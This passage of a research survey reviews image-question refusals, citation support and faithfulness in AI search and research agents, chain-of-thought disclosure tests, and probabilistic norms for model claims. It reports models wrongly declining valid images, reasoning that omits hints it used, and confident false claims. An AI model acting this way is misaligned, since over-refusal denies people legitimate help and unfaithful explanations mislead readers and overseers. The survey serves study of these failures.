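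Training also made the models decline more questions that came with the right image. In four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that differed only in their random starting point, the share of valid images that the model wrongly declined rose from 2.6 per cent before training to between 3.5 and 25 per cent. After one training run, another model, InternVL3-8B, declined 44.3 per cent of valid images, and its accuracy on them fell from 52.9 to 35.9 per cent. Instructions in the prompt could lead to even more wrong refusals. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B was told to decide first whether the image suited the question, mirages almost disappeared, but it declined 71.4 per cent of the valid images. The study of tool failures could not have detected this kind of side effect, because it included no usable results.

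Another remedy is to check the image before showing the answer, without changing the model. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, used a separate vision model to measure how well parts of the image match the question, and combined this with a check for blank images and the answering model's own judgement. They tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K3, which are newer than those in the Stanford study. Three quarters of the test inputs had an unsuitable image. With an ordinary prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 answered about 76 per cent of these without expressing doubt, and GPT-5.4 about 97 per cent. This count is harsh because it includes replies that accurately describe the wrong image.

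With the detector, the share of all inputs that led to a mirage fell from 57.3–75.0 per cent to 5.9–7.2 per cent. Again, the system rejected some valid images. For Claude Opus 4.8, it classified 88.2 per cent of inputs correctly, while 6.2 per cent led to mirages. Most of the remaining 5.6 per cent were valid images that it rejected. Valid images made up a quarter of the inputs, so it may have rejected up to 22 per cent of them.

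Whether the extra refusals are acceptable depends on how often images are missing. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 questions arrive with a blank image. Based on the average results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the original model would give about 15 mirages and wrongly decline about 25 of the 980 valid images. The retrained model would give almost no mirages but would decline about 145 valid images. Retraining would therefore prevent about 15 mirages but add about 120 wrong refusals, which may be sensible when checking for skin cancer but annoying when asking about holiday photographs. The program that receives the upload can also catch this kind of failure more simply, by checking whether a file arrived and whether it is blank.

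A real image of the wrong thing is harder for the program to recognise, and the remedies are also weakest there. After retraining, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still gave mirages for 24.4 per cent of wrong images of the same kind. On one set of chest X-rays, the image-matching part of Miah and colleagues' detector did no better than chance at telling the right X-ray from another patient's. A question such as "Is there fluid in the left lung?" suits any chest X-ray, so the picture alone may not show that it belongs to somebody else. The model could read it correctly and still be wrong about the patient, and the hospital would have to catch the error by comparing the names on the file and the request.

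## Whether the cited evidence supports the claim and produced it

Search assistants attach links to their sentences, and many models write out reasoning before they answer. Readers tend to take both as a record of where an answer came from. A reader can open a linked page to check whether it supports the sentence, but finding out whether the model relied on that page is much harder, because the reply looks the same either way.

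### Measuring support

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual definition of support. A statement s is attributable to a source P if an ordinary reader would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to P, s". The statement has to make sense on its own once the reader knows the date, so "He was 25 years old" has to be expanded to "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". A page that gives his date of birth and the album's release date supports the expanded statement, even though the reader has to calculate his age. Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to other measures, so a sentence copied from a mistaken page still counts as attributable.

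Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, turned this idea into two scores that a program can calculate using a model trained to judge whether one text implies another. Citation recall is the share of statements that have at least one citation and follow from their cited passages taken together. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support their statements. A citation scores zero if the cited passages together don't support the statement, or if its own passage doesn't support the statement alone and the other cited passages do.

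Suppose an assistant has three passages about a bridge. Passage A, from the bridge authority, gives 1931 as the opening year. Passage B, from a guidebook, praises the view. Passage C, from a newspaper, reports that the council scrapped the toll in the year of the bridge's eightieth anniversary. The assistant writes four sentences:

| Statement | Citations | Supported? | Citations that contribute |
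|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1931. | A, B | Yes, by A | A |
| The toll ended in 2011. | A, C | Yes, by A and C together | A, C |
| About 30,000 vehicles cross it every day. | C | No | None |
| It is the oldest bridge in the city. | None | No | None |

Two of the four statements have full support, so recall is 50 per cent. Three of the five citations contribute, so precision is 60 per cent. Passage A contributes to the toll sentence because the anniversary gives a year only when combined with the opening date.

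The scores miss some things a reader would care about. If the assistant had written "The bridge opened in 1931 and carries 30,000 vehicles a day" and cited A, the sentence would score zero, although A supports half of it. An assistant that copied the top search result and cited it would score almost perfectly, which is why Gao and colleagues also measure whether answers are fluent and correct.

### How often citations fail

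Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026. They split the AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results, into 98,020 claims and compared each with the cited pages. About 11 per cent of the claims lacked support. Some 7 per cent were missing from the text the researchers could retrieve, and for another 4 per cent the sources contradicted the claim or disagreed about it. Their university's summary, WashU (2026), calls 11 per cent an upper limit because the software could not fully capture forum posts and videos, and some pages may have changed before the software retrieved them.

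Most answers can contain an unsupported claim even when only a small share of claims are unsupported. Only 41.9 per cent of the overviews had support for every claim. The published totals imply about 13 claims per overview. If each claim had an independent 11 per cent chance of being unsupported, only about 22 per cent of overviews would have support for every claim, so the unsupported claims seem to cluster in some overviews.

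In *Does the Citation Matter*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) found much weaker support when they sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026. A classifier found support for 47.1 per cent of the 12,175 cited statements it could check. On a sample of 100 statements, the classifier accepted 54, while human coders accepted 67. After correcting for this difference, the researchers estimated that 56.7 per cent of cited statements had support (95 per cent confidence interval 45.3 to 68.6). Of all statements, 20.8 per cent made factual claims with no citation. One overview advised a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but that advice appeared on none of its cited pages.

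The health questions were longer and harder than typical searches, but this can explain only part of the gap. By the classifier's count, support fell only from 52.2 per cent on the simplest questions to 46.3 per cent on the most complex. The two audits also used different checkers, and switching from the classifier to human coders changed the sample's figure by 13 points. A failure rate therefore depends on the questions and the checker as well as the product.

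News organisations have also checked assistants by hand. For the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The press release (EBU, 2025) reports major accuracy problems in 20 per cent of responses. Gemini had significant problems of some kind in 76 per cent of its responses, largely because of poor sourcing. All four products have changed since then.

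#### Research agents

"Deep research" agents run many searches and write long reports, so they have more chances to attach a claim to the wrong source. *DeepTRACE* (2025) puts citation accuracy between 40 and 80 per cent across the search engines and research agents it covers. *AI generated search tool answers are frequently filled with errors* reports that the audit used 303 queries and that 97.5 per cent of the statements in one research agent's reports were unsupported. A language model judged the statements, and its scores for factual support correlated with human scores at only 0.62, so the 97.5 per cent figure needs some caution. Citation accuracy was higher, at 78 to 94 per cent, on a benchmark of 100 PhD-level tasks cited in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). On another benchmark cited there, the best system reached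 65 per cent for citation quality.

Research agents also often cite real papers that only partly support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) covers 4,649 citations that three models gave while working on unsolved biomedical questions. All of them pointed to papers or trials that exist, so a reader who checked only for existence would have accepted every one. The cited work supported the claim in 37.4 per cent of cases, partly supported it in 46.7 per cent and did not support it in 15.9 per cent. With a second language model as judge, the unsupported share was 10.6 per cent.

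Models also exaggerate how closely a paper matches a question. In tests for *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), independent checks rejected 26 of 38 claims that a supplied paper had studied nearly the same thing as the question. With so few claims, the 95 per cent interval for the rejection rate runs from 38 to 100 per cent. When the models checked their own claims, they caught 21 of the 26 errors but also rejected 3 of the 12 correct claims.

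A citation can also go wrong after a model has used a good source. In some research systems, several agents read documents and pass notes to another agent, which writes the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame* (2026) describes a writing agent that paraphrased a note citing Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter but left out the citation. In another example, a sentence taken from one World Bank document was linked to a different one. In both cases, the agents relied on a source that a reader could not have found from the report.

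### Recalling an answer and then finding a source

Agnoli and colleagues also graded the health overviews against criteria written by physicians. The correlation between how well the citations supported an overview and how accurate it was came to only 0.01, though one would expect better-supported overviews to be more accurate if the cited pages had supplied the answers. Overviews without citations earned 40.4 per cent of the points for accuracy and completeness, and those with citations earned 39.2 per cent. The researchers suggest that the model may answer mainly from its weights, or may write the answer first and then look for pages that agree with it. They add that out-of-date web pages could also weaken the correlation, and their data can't separate these explanations.

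*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "post-rationalization" for writing an answer first and finding a citation for it afterwards. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Germany, and a search returns one page stating that Berlin is the capital and another praising Berlin's nightlife. The model already knows the answer, so it writes "Berlin" without using either page and then looks for one to cite. A reader can spot the mistake if it cites the nightlife page, but if it cites the page about the capital, the citation is correct and the reply is identical to one from a model that found the answer there.

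In this example, the claim is based on recall, whichever page the model cites, because recall produced it. Wallat and colleagues similarly define a citation as faithful only if the model retrieved the cited document and that document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

But evidence can affect a claim in the wrong way. In experiments by Fouilhé and colleagues, a paragraph about plant cells changed some models' answers about capital cities, and nobody would say those answers were based on the paragraph. A page that supports the answer could also affect it in the wrong way, for example by pushing a misleading passage into the middle of a long prompt, where the model uses that passage less. The page would then meet all three of Wallat and colleagues' conditions. Causal accounts of human belief face the same difficulty, and philosophers commonly respond by requiring the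 right kind of cause. For a citation, one could require that the answer change when the page names a different capital.

Philosophers also disagree about whether someone knows a thing when they have good evidence for it but believe it for another reason. Keith Lehrer (1971) imagined a lawyer who believes his client is innocent because of a tarot reading. The reading prompts him to look at the case again, and he finds a complicated but sound proof of innocence. Lehrer thought the lawyer knows his client is innocent, because he has and understands the proof, even though only the cards make him believe it. Defenders of causal accounts disagree. Some would say he knows only if the proof has started to sustain his belief, so that he would have doubts if he found a flaw in it.

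The distinction between what starts a belief and what sustains it helps in judging citation software. Suppose a model drafts an answer from memory and the software then searches for sources. If the software removes or corrects every sentence that no page supports, the published answer depends on the pages, even though the draft did not. If it only attaches the closest match to each sentence, the pages have no effect on the answer. Wallat and colleagues regard citations added after the answer as unfaithful by design. Their criticism is fair when the software only attaches the closest match, but too harsh when it can reject unsupported sentences.

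Citations added after an answer was written used to be easy to recognise because they often didn't support it. In 2023, Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer from memory, then attached the best-matching passages. The answers contained 38.3 per cent of the expected facts, almost as many as the 40.4 per cent when the model saw the passages first. But citation recall, the share of statements fully supported by their citations, was only 26.7 per cent, compared with 73.6 per cent. Better search software would find a supporting page more often, which would make such citations more correct but no more faithful, since the model would still have answered without using the page.

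### Removing, altering and planting evidence

The simplest way to test whether a model relied on a page is to remove the page and ask again. If the answer disappears, it depended on the page. If the answer stays the same, the result is harder to interpret. The page and the model's recall may each have been enough to produce the answer, so the page may still have contributed to it the first time.

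Changing the page is often more informative. GPT-4o changed its answer about a drug dose to match the page that Wu and colleagues supplied, which is good evidence that it relied on the page. When the model's recall and the page agree, a researcher can replace "Berlin" with "Bonn" on the page and see whether the answer changes to match. If it does, the page can override the model's recall. The original page may still have had no effect, because the conflict may make the model use text that it would otherwise have ignored.

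Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model cites documents for what they state. They had Command R+, a model trained to answer from documents, respond to questions with citations. They then added a few words from its answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to a different document and asked again. These fragments establish nothing by themselves, so they give the model no reason to cite the altered document. Among replies that repeated the original statement, Command R+ cited the altered document 57 per cent of the time if it was relevant but previously uncited, 55 per cent if the model had already cited it for something else, and 12 per cent if it was a random document.

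*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) added a missing control by counting how often a model cites the same document without the planted words. When any citation in the answer counted, the control rate was 100 per cent for documents that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer, so a raw figure like the 55 per cent may have little to do with the planted words. The control rate was zero for relevant documents that the model had not cited.

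With this control, the researchers still found the effect in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but it was smaller. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of an unrelated Batman television episode, the model cited the summary instead, although the article was still there. Citations moved in this way for 9.1 to 14.8 per cent of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia pages and for 2.9 per cent on a set using other web pages. These rates are lower than 57 per cent partly because the models and methods of counting differed.

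Khan and Bhuyan's experiment measures how easily matching words can move a citation, which is narrower than their conclusion that roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful. The model may have learned about Ledger from the article in the first run and still chosen its citation by matching words in the second. Conversely, a model that answers from recall and always cites the right article would pass the test. The true share of unfaithful citations could therefore be higher or lower than one in seven.

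They also tested three search agents made by training the same model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The training did not make citations harder to move. Overall, two agents stayed close to the original model and the third did slightly worse. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more, and the agents had to use supplied passages instead of running their own searches. Still, there was little reason to expect an improvement, because an agent earned the same reward whichever page it cited.

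### Whether written reasoning shows what produced an answer

Many models write a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before their final answer. As with citations, researchers can change the evidence and check whether the explanation changes to match. They add a hint to the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", and look for cases in which the model switches to C. If the hint caused the switch, a complete account of the reasoning would include the hint.

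Suppose a model doesn't choose C on any of 100 questions, then switches to C on 40 of them when given a hint. If its reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those 40 cases, the disclosure rate is 25 per cent. Some switches would have happened anyway, because models don't always give the same answer twice. If 4 of the 40 were due to chance, the hint caused about 36, and the corrected rate is 10/36, or 28 per cent.

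Anthropic researchers used a test of this kind, with a correction for chance, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, including a user's opinion, a visual pattern marking the right option and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than reasoning that included it, so the omissions weren't just for brevity. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the disclosure rate at first, but the rate levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on a harder one.

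Leaving out a hint doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false. A student who notices that a friend chose C may still solve the problem properly and write down only the working. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects that the hint test confuses incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. In some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. The paper also found that hints could affect an answer through written steps that never mentioned them.

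The hints in these experiments are also very easy to use, since a model can copy "C" without working anything out in writing. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a similar test with clues that required complicated working. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* reports that the models nearly always revealed in their reasoning that they were using the clue. The low rates in Anthropic's study are therefore good evidence that a model can hide a simple influence, such as a user's opinion, but much weaker evidence about a long calculation, where the model needs the written steps to reach the answer.

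One can test whether a model uses its written steps by inserting an error or cutting the reasoning short and seeing whether the answer changes. Wallat and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models depended heavily on their reasoning for some tasks and barely used it for others. Even when the answer depends on the steps, the steps may omit something that shaped them. For example, after a user insists on 1933, a model might write "The town's records point to 1933" and base its answer on that argument, without mentioning that it looked for the argument because of the user.

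### What a correct citation is worth

If a cited page supports a claim, a reader can rely on the page for that claim, whether or not the model used the page to produce it. Someone who sees the opening date in the bridge authority's records no longer needs to trust the model about the date. However, a correct citation is little evidence that the other sentences in the reply are true. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) describes a session in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced accurate tables from his experiment's files along with three false claims about his paper and its methods, in the same confident tone. This is a single case, but checking the numbers would not have exposed the false claims.

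How much a page supports a claim also depends on how the model found it. Suppose the date 1931 is as likely to be right as wrong, and a web page about the bridge gives 1931 with probability 0.8 if that date is right and 0.1 if it is wrong. If the model opens one page without knowing which date it gives and finds 1931, the probability that 1931 is right rises to 89 per cent. If instead the model recalls 1931 and looks through 20 pages for one that agrees, and the pages err independently, it will almost certainly find one if 1931 is right. But it will also find one 88 per cent of the time if 1931 is wrong (1 − 0.9²⁰), so finding one raises the probability only to about 53 per cent.

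In both cases, the reader follows the link and sees a page that gives 1931. To tell them apart, the reader would need to know how many pages the model opened and how many gave another date. This matters much less if the link leads to the bridge authority's own records, which are rarely wrong. There is also only one set of them, so the model could not have kept searching until it found one that matched its answer.

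## The norms for moving from evidence to claim

A page that gives 1931 as a bridge's opening date supports the claim that the bridge opened in 1931. Inferential norms are standards for what a model may conclude from such evidence, how confidently it should state the conclusion, and what should lead it to retract it. Five of these norms bear most directly on what models write.

| Norm | Requirement | Example of a breach |
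|---|---|---|
| Logical consistency | Do not make claims that cannot all be true | "The bridge opened in 1931" and, two paragraphs later, "No bridge stood here before 1933" |
| Probabilistic coherence | Degrees of confidence must obey the laws of probability, so confidence in a claim and in its denial must add up to 100 per cent | 60 per cent confidence that the bridge is open and 50 per cent that it is closed |
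| Updating by Bayes' rule | After learning E, be as confident in H as one previously was in H given E | Staying at odds of 4 to 1 after a traffic record that is 19 times likelier if the bridge is open |
| Withdrawal | Stop relying on a claim when something defeats its support | Repeating "The bridge is open" after learning that the sensor broke yesterday |
| Warranted assertion | Claim no more, and with no more certainty, than the evidence supports | "The bridge is certainly safe for lorries", based on a page about its toll |

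Strict consistency may be too demanding a standard for a long text. Suppose a book makes 500 independent claims, each 99 per cent likely to be true. The author should stand by each claim, but the chance that all of them are true is under 1 per cent, so the author should also believe that at least one is false. Those beliefs cannot all be true. Some philosophers conclude that coherent probabilities are a better standard for large bodies of claims, though it is still reasonable to expect consistency from a few sentences in one reply.

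Evidence can defeat a claim's support in different ways. A photograph of the lowered barrier is a rebutting defeater because it suggests that the bridge is closed. News that the sensor broke is an undercutting defeater because the traffic record no longer gives any reason to think the bridge is open, though it may well be. In either case, withdrawing the claim that the bridge is open means also withdrawing any claims that depended on it, such as an estimate of when the commuter will arrive.

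Philosophers also disagree about how much evidence a plain assertion needs. Timothy Williamson argues that people should assert only what they know. This would explain why it seems wrong to tell someone before the draw that their lottery ticket will lose, even when the odds against it are a million to one. Others require only a well-supported belief. On either view, adding "probably" makes the claim weaker and easier to support.

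### Which models the norms apply to

In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) call something "arational" if these norms don't apply to it, as with a toaster. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, because the norms do apply and the person fails to meet them. Hofweber and colleagues argue that base models, trained only to predict text, are generally arational, but that models trained further for truthfulness fall under the norms of consistency and coherence.

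Hofweber and colleagues grant that a model's internal states represent the world, but they argue that this isn't enough for belief, because people also represent the world when they imagine things. Someone who falsely believes they are head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, while someone who only imagines it has not, so truth is the standard of correctness for beliefs. A base model's internal states are instead judged by whether they help predict the training text. A false but simple picture of the world could meet that standard perfectly, so Hofweber and colleagues conclude that these states are not beliefs.

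Hofweber and colleagues make a similar argument about consistency. People learn from a world without contradictions, so if their beliefs contradict each other, at least one must be false. A base model is trained to match text that is full of contradictions. If human raters then reward truthful replies, training selects internal states partly for how well they serve truth, and a contradiction becomes a fault. Hofweber and colleagues think the same could hold for a model trained on text chosen for its accuracy, or for one properly connected to a camera.

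For degrees of confidence, they rely on a proof by the philosopher James Joyce (1998). It scores confidence by its squared distance from the truth, which counts as 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, so lower scores are better. Take the incoherent confidence of 0.6 in "open" and 0.5 in "closed":

- If the bridge is open, the score is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.5)² = 0.41.
- If it is closed, the score is (0 − 0.6)² + (1 − 0.5)² = 0.61.

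Changing these figures to 0.55 and 0.45 improves the score whichever claim is true, to 0.405 or 0.605. Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of figures, some coherent set scores better whichever claims are true. Anything that aims at accuracy therefore has a reason to be coherent.

The argument about base models is persuasive for a whole body of training text but weaker for a single document. Different websites may give different opening dates, but a page that gives 1931 rarely gives 1933 later. Training a model to predict text therefore rewards consistency within a document, even when truth is not a goal.

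For models with further training, much depends on what that training rewarded. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that raters can reward only what they believe to be true. Raters may also prefer replies that agree with them, and most benchmarks reward guessing. If selection gives internal states their purpose, a model's states may therefore have several purposes. Outsiders usually can't check how much weight truthfulness had in training.

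Hofweber and colleagues are least convincing on updating. They hold that Bayes' rule does not yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a system without perception. But they count what people learn from one another in conversation as evidence, and a user's remark or a document in the context is much the same kind of evidence. Reading a document does not change the model's weights, but one can still compare the model's confidence with and without the document and ask whether the difference is the right size.

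Testing whether a model meets the norms is also difficult, because a model that contradicts itself may have failed to be rational or may have learned contradictory training text well. Hofweber and colleagues describe a companion experiment in which they trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text whose incoherence they could measure. The model's probabilities tracked the amount of incoherence in the text. They think this supports the view that rational norms influence models, but a system that only learned to match its data would show the same pattern.

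People can apply the norms to a model's replies without deciding whether the model is rational, just as they can call a railway timetable faulty for listing two departure times for the same train.

### Confidence in probabilities and in words

To test for coherence, researchers need a way to measure a model's confidence in a claim. Hofweber and colleagues propose asking "Is it the case that p?" and adding up the probabilities of all the ways the model could agree, such as "yes" and "sure". They do the same for disagreement and define confidence, or credence, as:

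credence in p = P(agree) / (P(agree) + P(disagree))

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.54 to agreeing that the bridge is open, 0.06 to disagreeing and 0.40 to other replies, such as a refusal to answer. Excluding the other replies, its credence that the bridge is open is 0.54/0.60, or 90 per cent. If a researcher asks whether the bridge is closed, the result should be 10 per cent.

This measure may reflect habits of answering as well as confidence. A model trained to be agreeable might assign a high probability to "yes" for both questions. Its credences would then be incoherent by the definition, even though it might only be inclined to say yes. Hofweber and colleagues add that the measure would fail for a model that had learned to lie.

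A model can also state its confidence in words, as in "I'm 90 per cent sure" or "It's certain that". Hofweber and colleagues leave such phrases out of their measure of credence so that they can compare stated confidence with credence. They suggest a further norm, that a model should say it is certain only if its credence is very high. This norm matters because readers normally see only the words.

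Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, compared models' stated confidence with their token probabilities and with how often they repeated an answer when asked the same question several times. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, two OpenAI models from 2024, questions with different kinds of evidence. The table shows GPT-3.5-turbo's average stated confidence and accuracy on a set of science questions.

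| Evidence with the question | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 67.0% |
| A correct explanation | 94.3% | 84.1% |
| About half of that explanation | 92.8% | 77.0% |
| The explanation, plus sentences contradicting half of it | 94.5% | 84.7% |
| The right answer, reached by guessing or vague memory | 83.5% | 85.4% |
| The explanation with every sentence replaced by a conflicting one | 82.7% | 57.2% |
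| An explanation for a different question | 71.4% | 53.0% |

The clearest breach of Bayes' rule is in the last row, where an irrelevant explanation lowered both confidence and accuracy by about 14 percentage points. Explanations from a completely different field had a smaller effect than explanations from the same field. This suggests the model partly treated related but irrelevant text as evidence.

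The results for conflicting evidence are harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues expected confidence to fall, but in most of their tests it did not fall significantly. However, they measured confidence in whatever answer the model gave. A model that switches from its original answer to the one in the false explanation may be just as confident in the new answer without violating Bayes' rule. A better test would track the model's confidence in one fixed answer.

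The conflicting evidence produced extreme overconfidence. On a set of mathematical word problems, GPT-3.5-turbo answered 2 per cent correctly after reading conflicting working, and its average stated confidence was 93 per cent. Without any working, it answered 8 per cent correctly and its average stated confidence was 74 per cent. Even if the model had good reason to trust the working, its stated confidence would have badly misled a reader who relied on it.

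Kim and colleagues also varied the quality of the evidence, such as whether it came from a reputable source or an anonymous post. Better evidence raised stated confidence and the consistency of repeated answers, but not confidence measured by token probabilities. When the evidence led to the right answer by luck, token probabilities and repeated answers showed slightly more confidence, while stated confidence did not change significantly. So a researcher who used only one measure could reach the wrong conclusion about whether a model responds to the quality of its evidence.

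The models were sometimes less accurate when given evidence from better sources, which Kim and colleagues describe as overconfidence. However, the evidence contained the right answer whether its source was good or bad. Trusting an anonymous post as much as a laboratory report therefore didn't reduce the models' accuracy in the test, although it often would elsewhere.

### Tests of updating

A model might move its confidence in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested this with base models. In one example, a speaker names a favourite author, and the researchers compare the probabilities of "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" before and after the speaker says "I prefer reading social observers." In a separate run, they name the author and measure how likely the model finds the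 remark. Writing A and S for the two authors and x for the remark, Bayes' rule requires:

log [P(A | x) / P(S | x)] − log [P(A) / P(S)] = log [P(x | A) / P(x | S)]

The left side is how far the odds moved, and the right side is how far they should have moved given the model's own probabilities. Over 6,460 comparisons, the correlation between the two sides was 0.48 for a GPT-2 model with 140 million parameters and 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 15 billion. The correlation generally rose with model size.

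All the models shifted their odds too little in response to the evidence. As the evidence grew stronger, the Qwen model's log odds shifted by about 48 per cent of the required amount. If a remark favoured Austen by 9 to 1, even odds would typically become about 3 to 1. Some of this shortfall could come from measurement, because noise in the estimated strength of the evidence also makes the response look weaker. Imran and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

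These results complicate the division between base models and models trained for truthfulness. Training a model only to predict text seems to make it conform to Bayes' rule to some extent, probably because people who say they like social observers are more likely to name Austen. But this partial conformity doesn't show that the model is obliged to follow the rule, so Hofweber and colleagues could accept the results.

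Some models make the opposite error and give up their starting view too easily. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes a test in which a model with a strong view on a hypothesis received 25 facts that supported the hypothesis and 25 that contradicted it. If the two sets have equal weight, Bayes' rule leaves the odds where they started, but the model's confidence dropped to 0.51, close to a coin toss. A program that explicitly combined the model's starting view with the evidence gave 0.74. The paper suggests that training models to follow instructions makes them rely entirely on the context, which fits how readily many chatbots adopt a document's answer.

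Close agreement with Bayes' rule can also be too easy to achieve. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) took studies originally done with people and repeated them with GPT-4o and a Claude model. The models' final probabilities were close to those Bayes' rule gave from their own earlier answers, though with significant deviations. But in one of the studies, 75 per cent of GPT-4o's final probabilities and 89 per cent of Claude's were at least 95 per cent. When nearly every answer is close to certainty, a test can't show whether a model distinguishes moderate evidence from strong evidence.

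Updating is harder over a long exchange. *BayesBench* (Jiang and Efroni, 2026) tests models on evidence that arrives over many turns. Among seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the larger ones inferred a hidden quantity better but did not reliably make better predictions from it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applied the same kind of correlation as Imran and colleagues to models playing games with incomplete information. As play went on, the models' beliefs followed Bayes' rule less closely, both those read from their internal states and those they stated in words.

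#### Reasoning, code and training

Newer models do much better when they can reason in steps and run code. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), models played a game of twenty questions about animals and classified invented proteins from the results of simulated experiments. The protein task has a correct answer at each stage because the researchers set the starting probabilities and how each class of protein produces results. Models without reasoning generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact probabilities and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. With code, they could also closely approximate answers that have no exact formula.

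Filbry and colleagues also test coherence by asking for probabilities of related events, sometimes in one chat and sometimes in separate ones. For example, a film can't be more likely to score at least 95 per cent on a review site than at least 90 per cent. Separate chats make the test harder because the model has no access to its earlier answers and can't adjust the new ones to fit.

This is strong evidence that current models can do the calculation, which earlier tests often suggested they could not. It is weaker evidence that they can weigh ordinary sources, because nobody tells a model how often a local history page gives a wrong date. *BASIL* (2025), which studies sycophancy, needs no outside answer because it compares a model's new confidence with what Bayes' rule gives from the model's own starting point. This detects inconsistency, but a model that treated horoscopes as excellent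 evidence could pass by updating on them consistently.

Developers can also train models to update better on evidence. Qiu and colleagues (2026), cited by Filbry and colleagues, fine-tuned models to make Bayesian updates in tasks where evidence arrives step by step. This training is easiest in games and simulations, where a program can calculate the right answer and reward it. But a model might learn the arithmetic there without learning how much to trust a newspaper. The gap Jiang and Efroni found between inference and prediction is another reason to test a model on tasks outside its training. Editing a model's weights is a less promising way to revise its claims, because current methods fall far short of what an ideal Bayesian would do, according to Hofweber and colleagues.

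### Claims as commitments

This report has so far treated a claim as something with a probability. Philosophers in a tradition that began with Wilfrid Sellars in the 1950s treat it as a move in a social practice, like a move in a game. Sellars described three kinds of move. A driver who sees a lowered barrier and says "The bridge is closed" moves from the world into language. When the driver concludes "So I can't take the usual road to the station", that is a move within language. When the driver decides "I'll turn round" and turns the car, that is a move from language to action. Sellars denied that experience simply gives people ready-made evidence, and he held that even to make the first report, the driver must understand what follows from it.

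A text-only model can make only the moves within language. Tools seem to let it move from language to action as well, for example by calling a taxi company. A traffic service also gives it information about the world, but usually in words and numbers, so the engineers who built the sensor have already arranged the step from the world into language. A photograph is a better candidate for that step because the model has to produce the description itself.

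Robert Brandom, who developed Sellars's ideas, holds that a sentence's meaning depends on its role in reasoning, a view called inferentialism. According to his lectures *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism* (Brandom, 2018), making a claim means taking on a commitment, and others can always ask what entitles the speaker to it. A driver who says "The bridge is closed" is committed to "Cars can't cross it" and can't consistently add "The bridge is open". Seeing the barrier entitles the driver to the claim, while someone who only guesses has the same commitment without the entitlement. People keep track of each other's commitments and entitlements, much as players keep score. On this view, a speaker who loses the entitlement to a claim must withdraw it.

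#### Do models follow norms or only match patterns?

*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) argues that inferentialism suits language models well. The models' training text is full of inferences such as "It's an apple, so it's a fruit", and they learn to make these inferences without programmed rules of logic. The theory also doesn't require speakers to have private intentions for their words to have meaning. Arai and Tsugawa argue that human feedback supplies the social part. When raters mark a reply as bad, they impose a sanction, and the model's later replies change.

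They go too far in proposing that truth for chatbots is a matter of consensus between models and people. If raters wrongly prefer 1933 as the bridge's opening date, their feedback will train the model to give that date, even though the bridge opened in 1931. Brandom himself distinguishes what people treat as correct from what is correct. Their comparison of feedback with social correction doesn't depend on the consensus theory.

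Sambrotta (2026), in a commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons", rejects that comparison as well. He draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and merely behaving in a way that fits it. A falling stone fits the law of gravity, but it doesn't follow the law and can't make a mistake about it. Sambrotta argues that correcting a child means treating the child as answerable for what they said, whereas feedback on a model only adjusts which words are likely to follow others. He concludes that a chatbot's replies are simulations of assertions, because no agent in the system commits to them.

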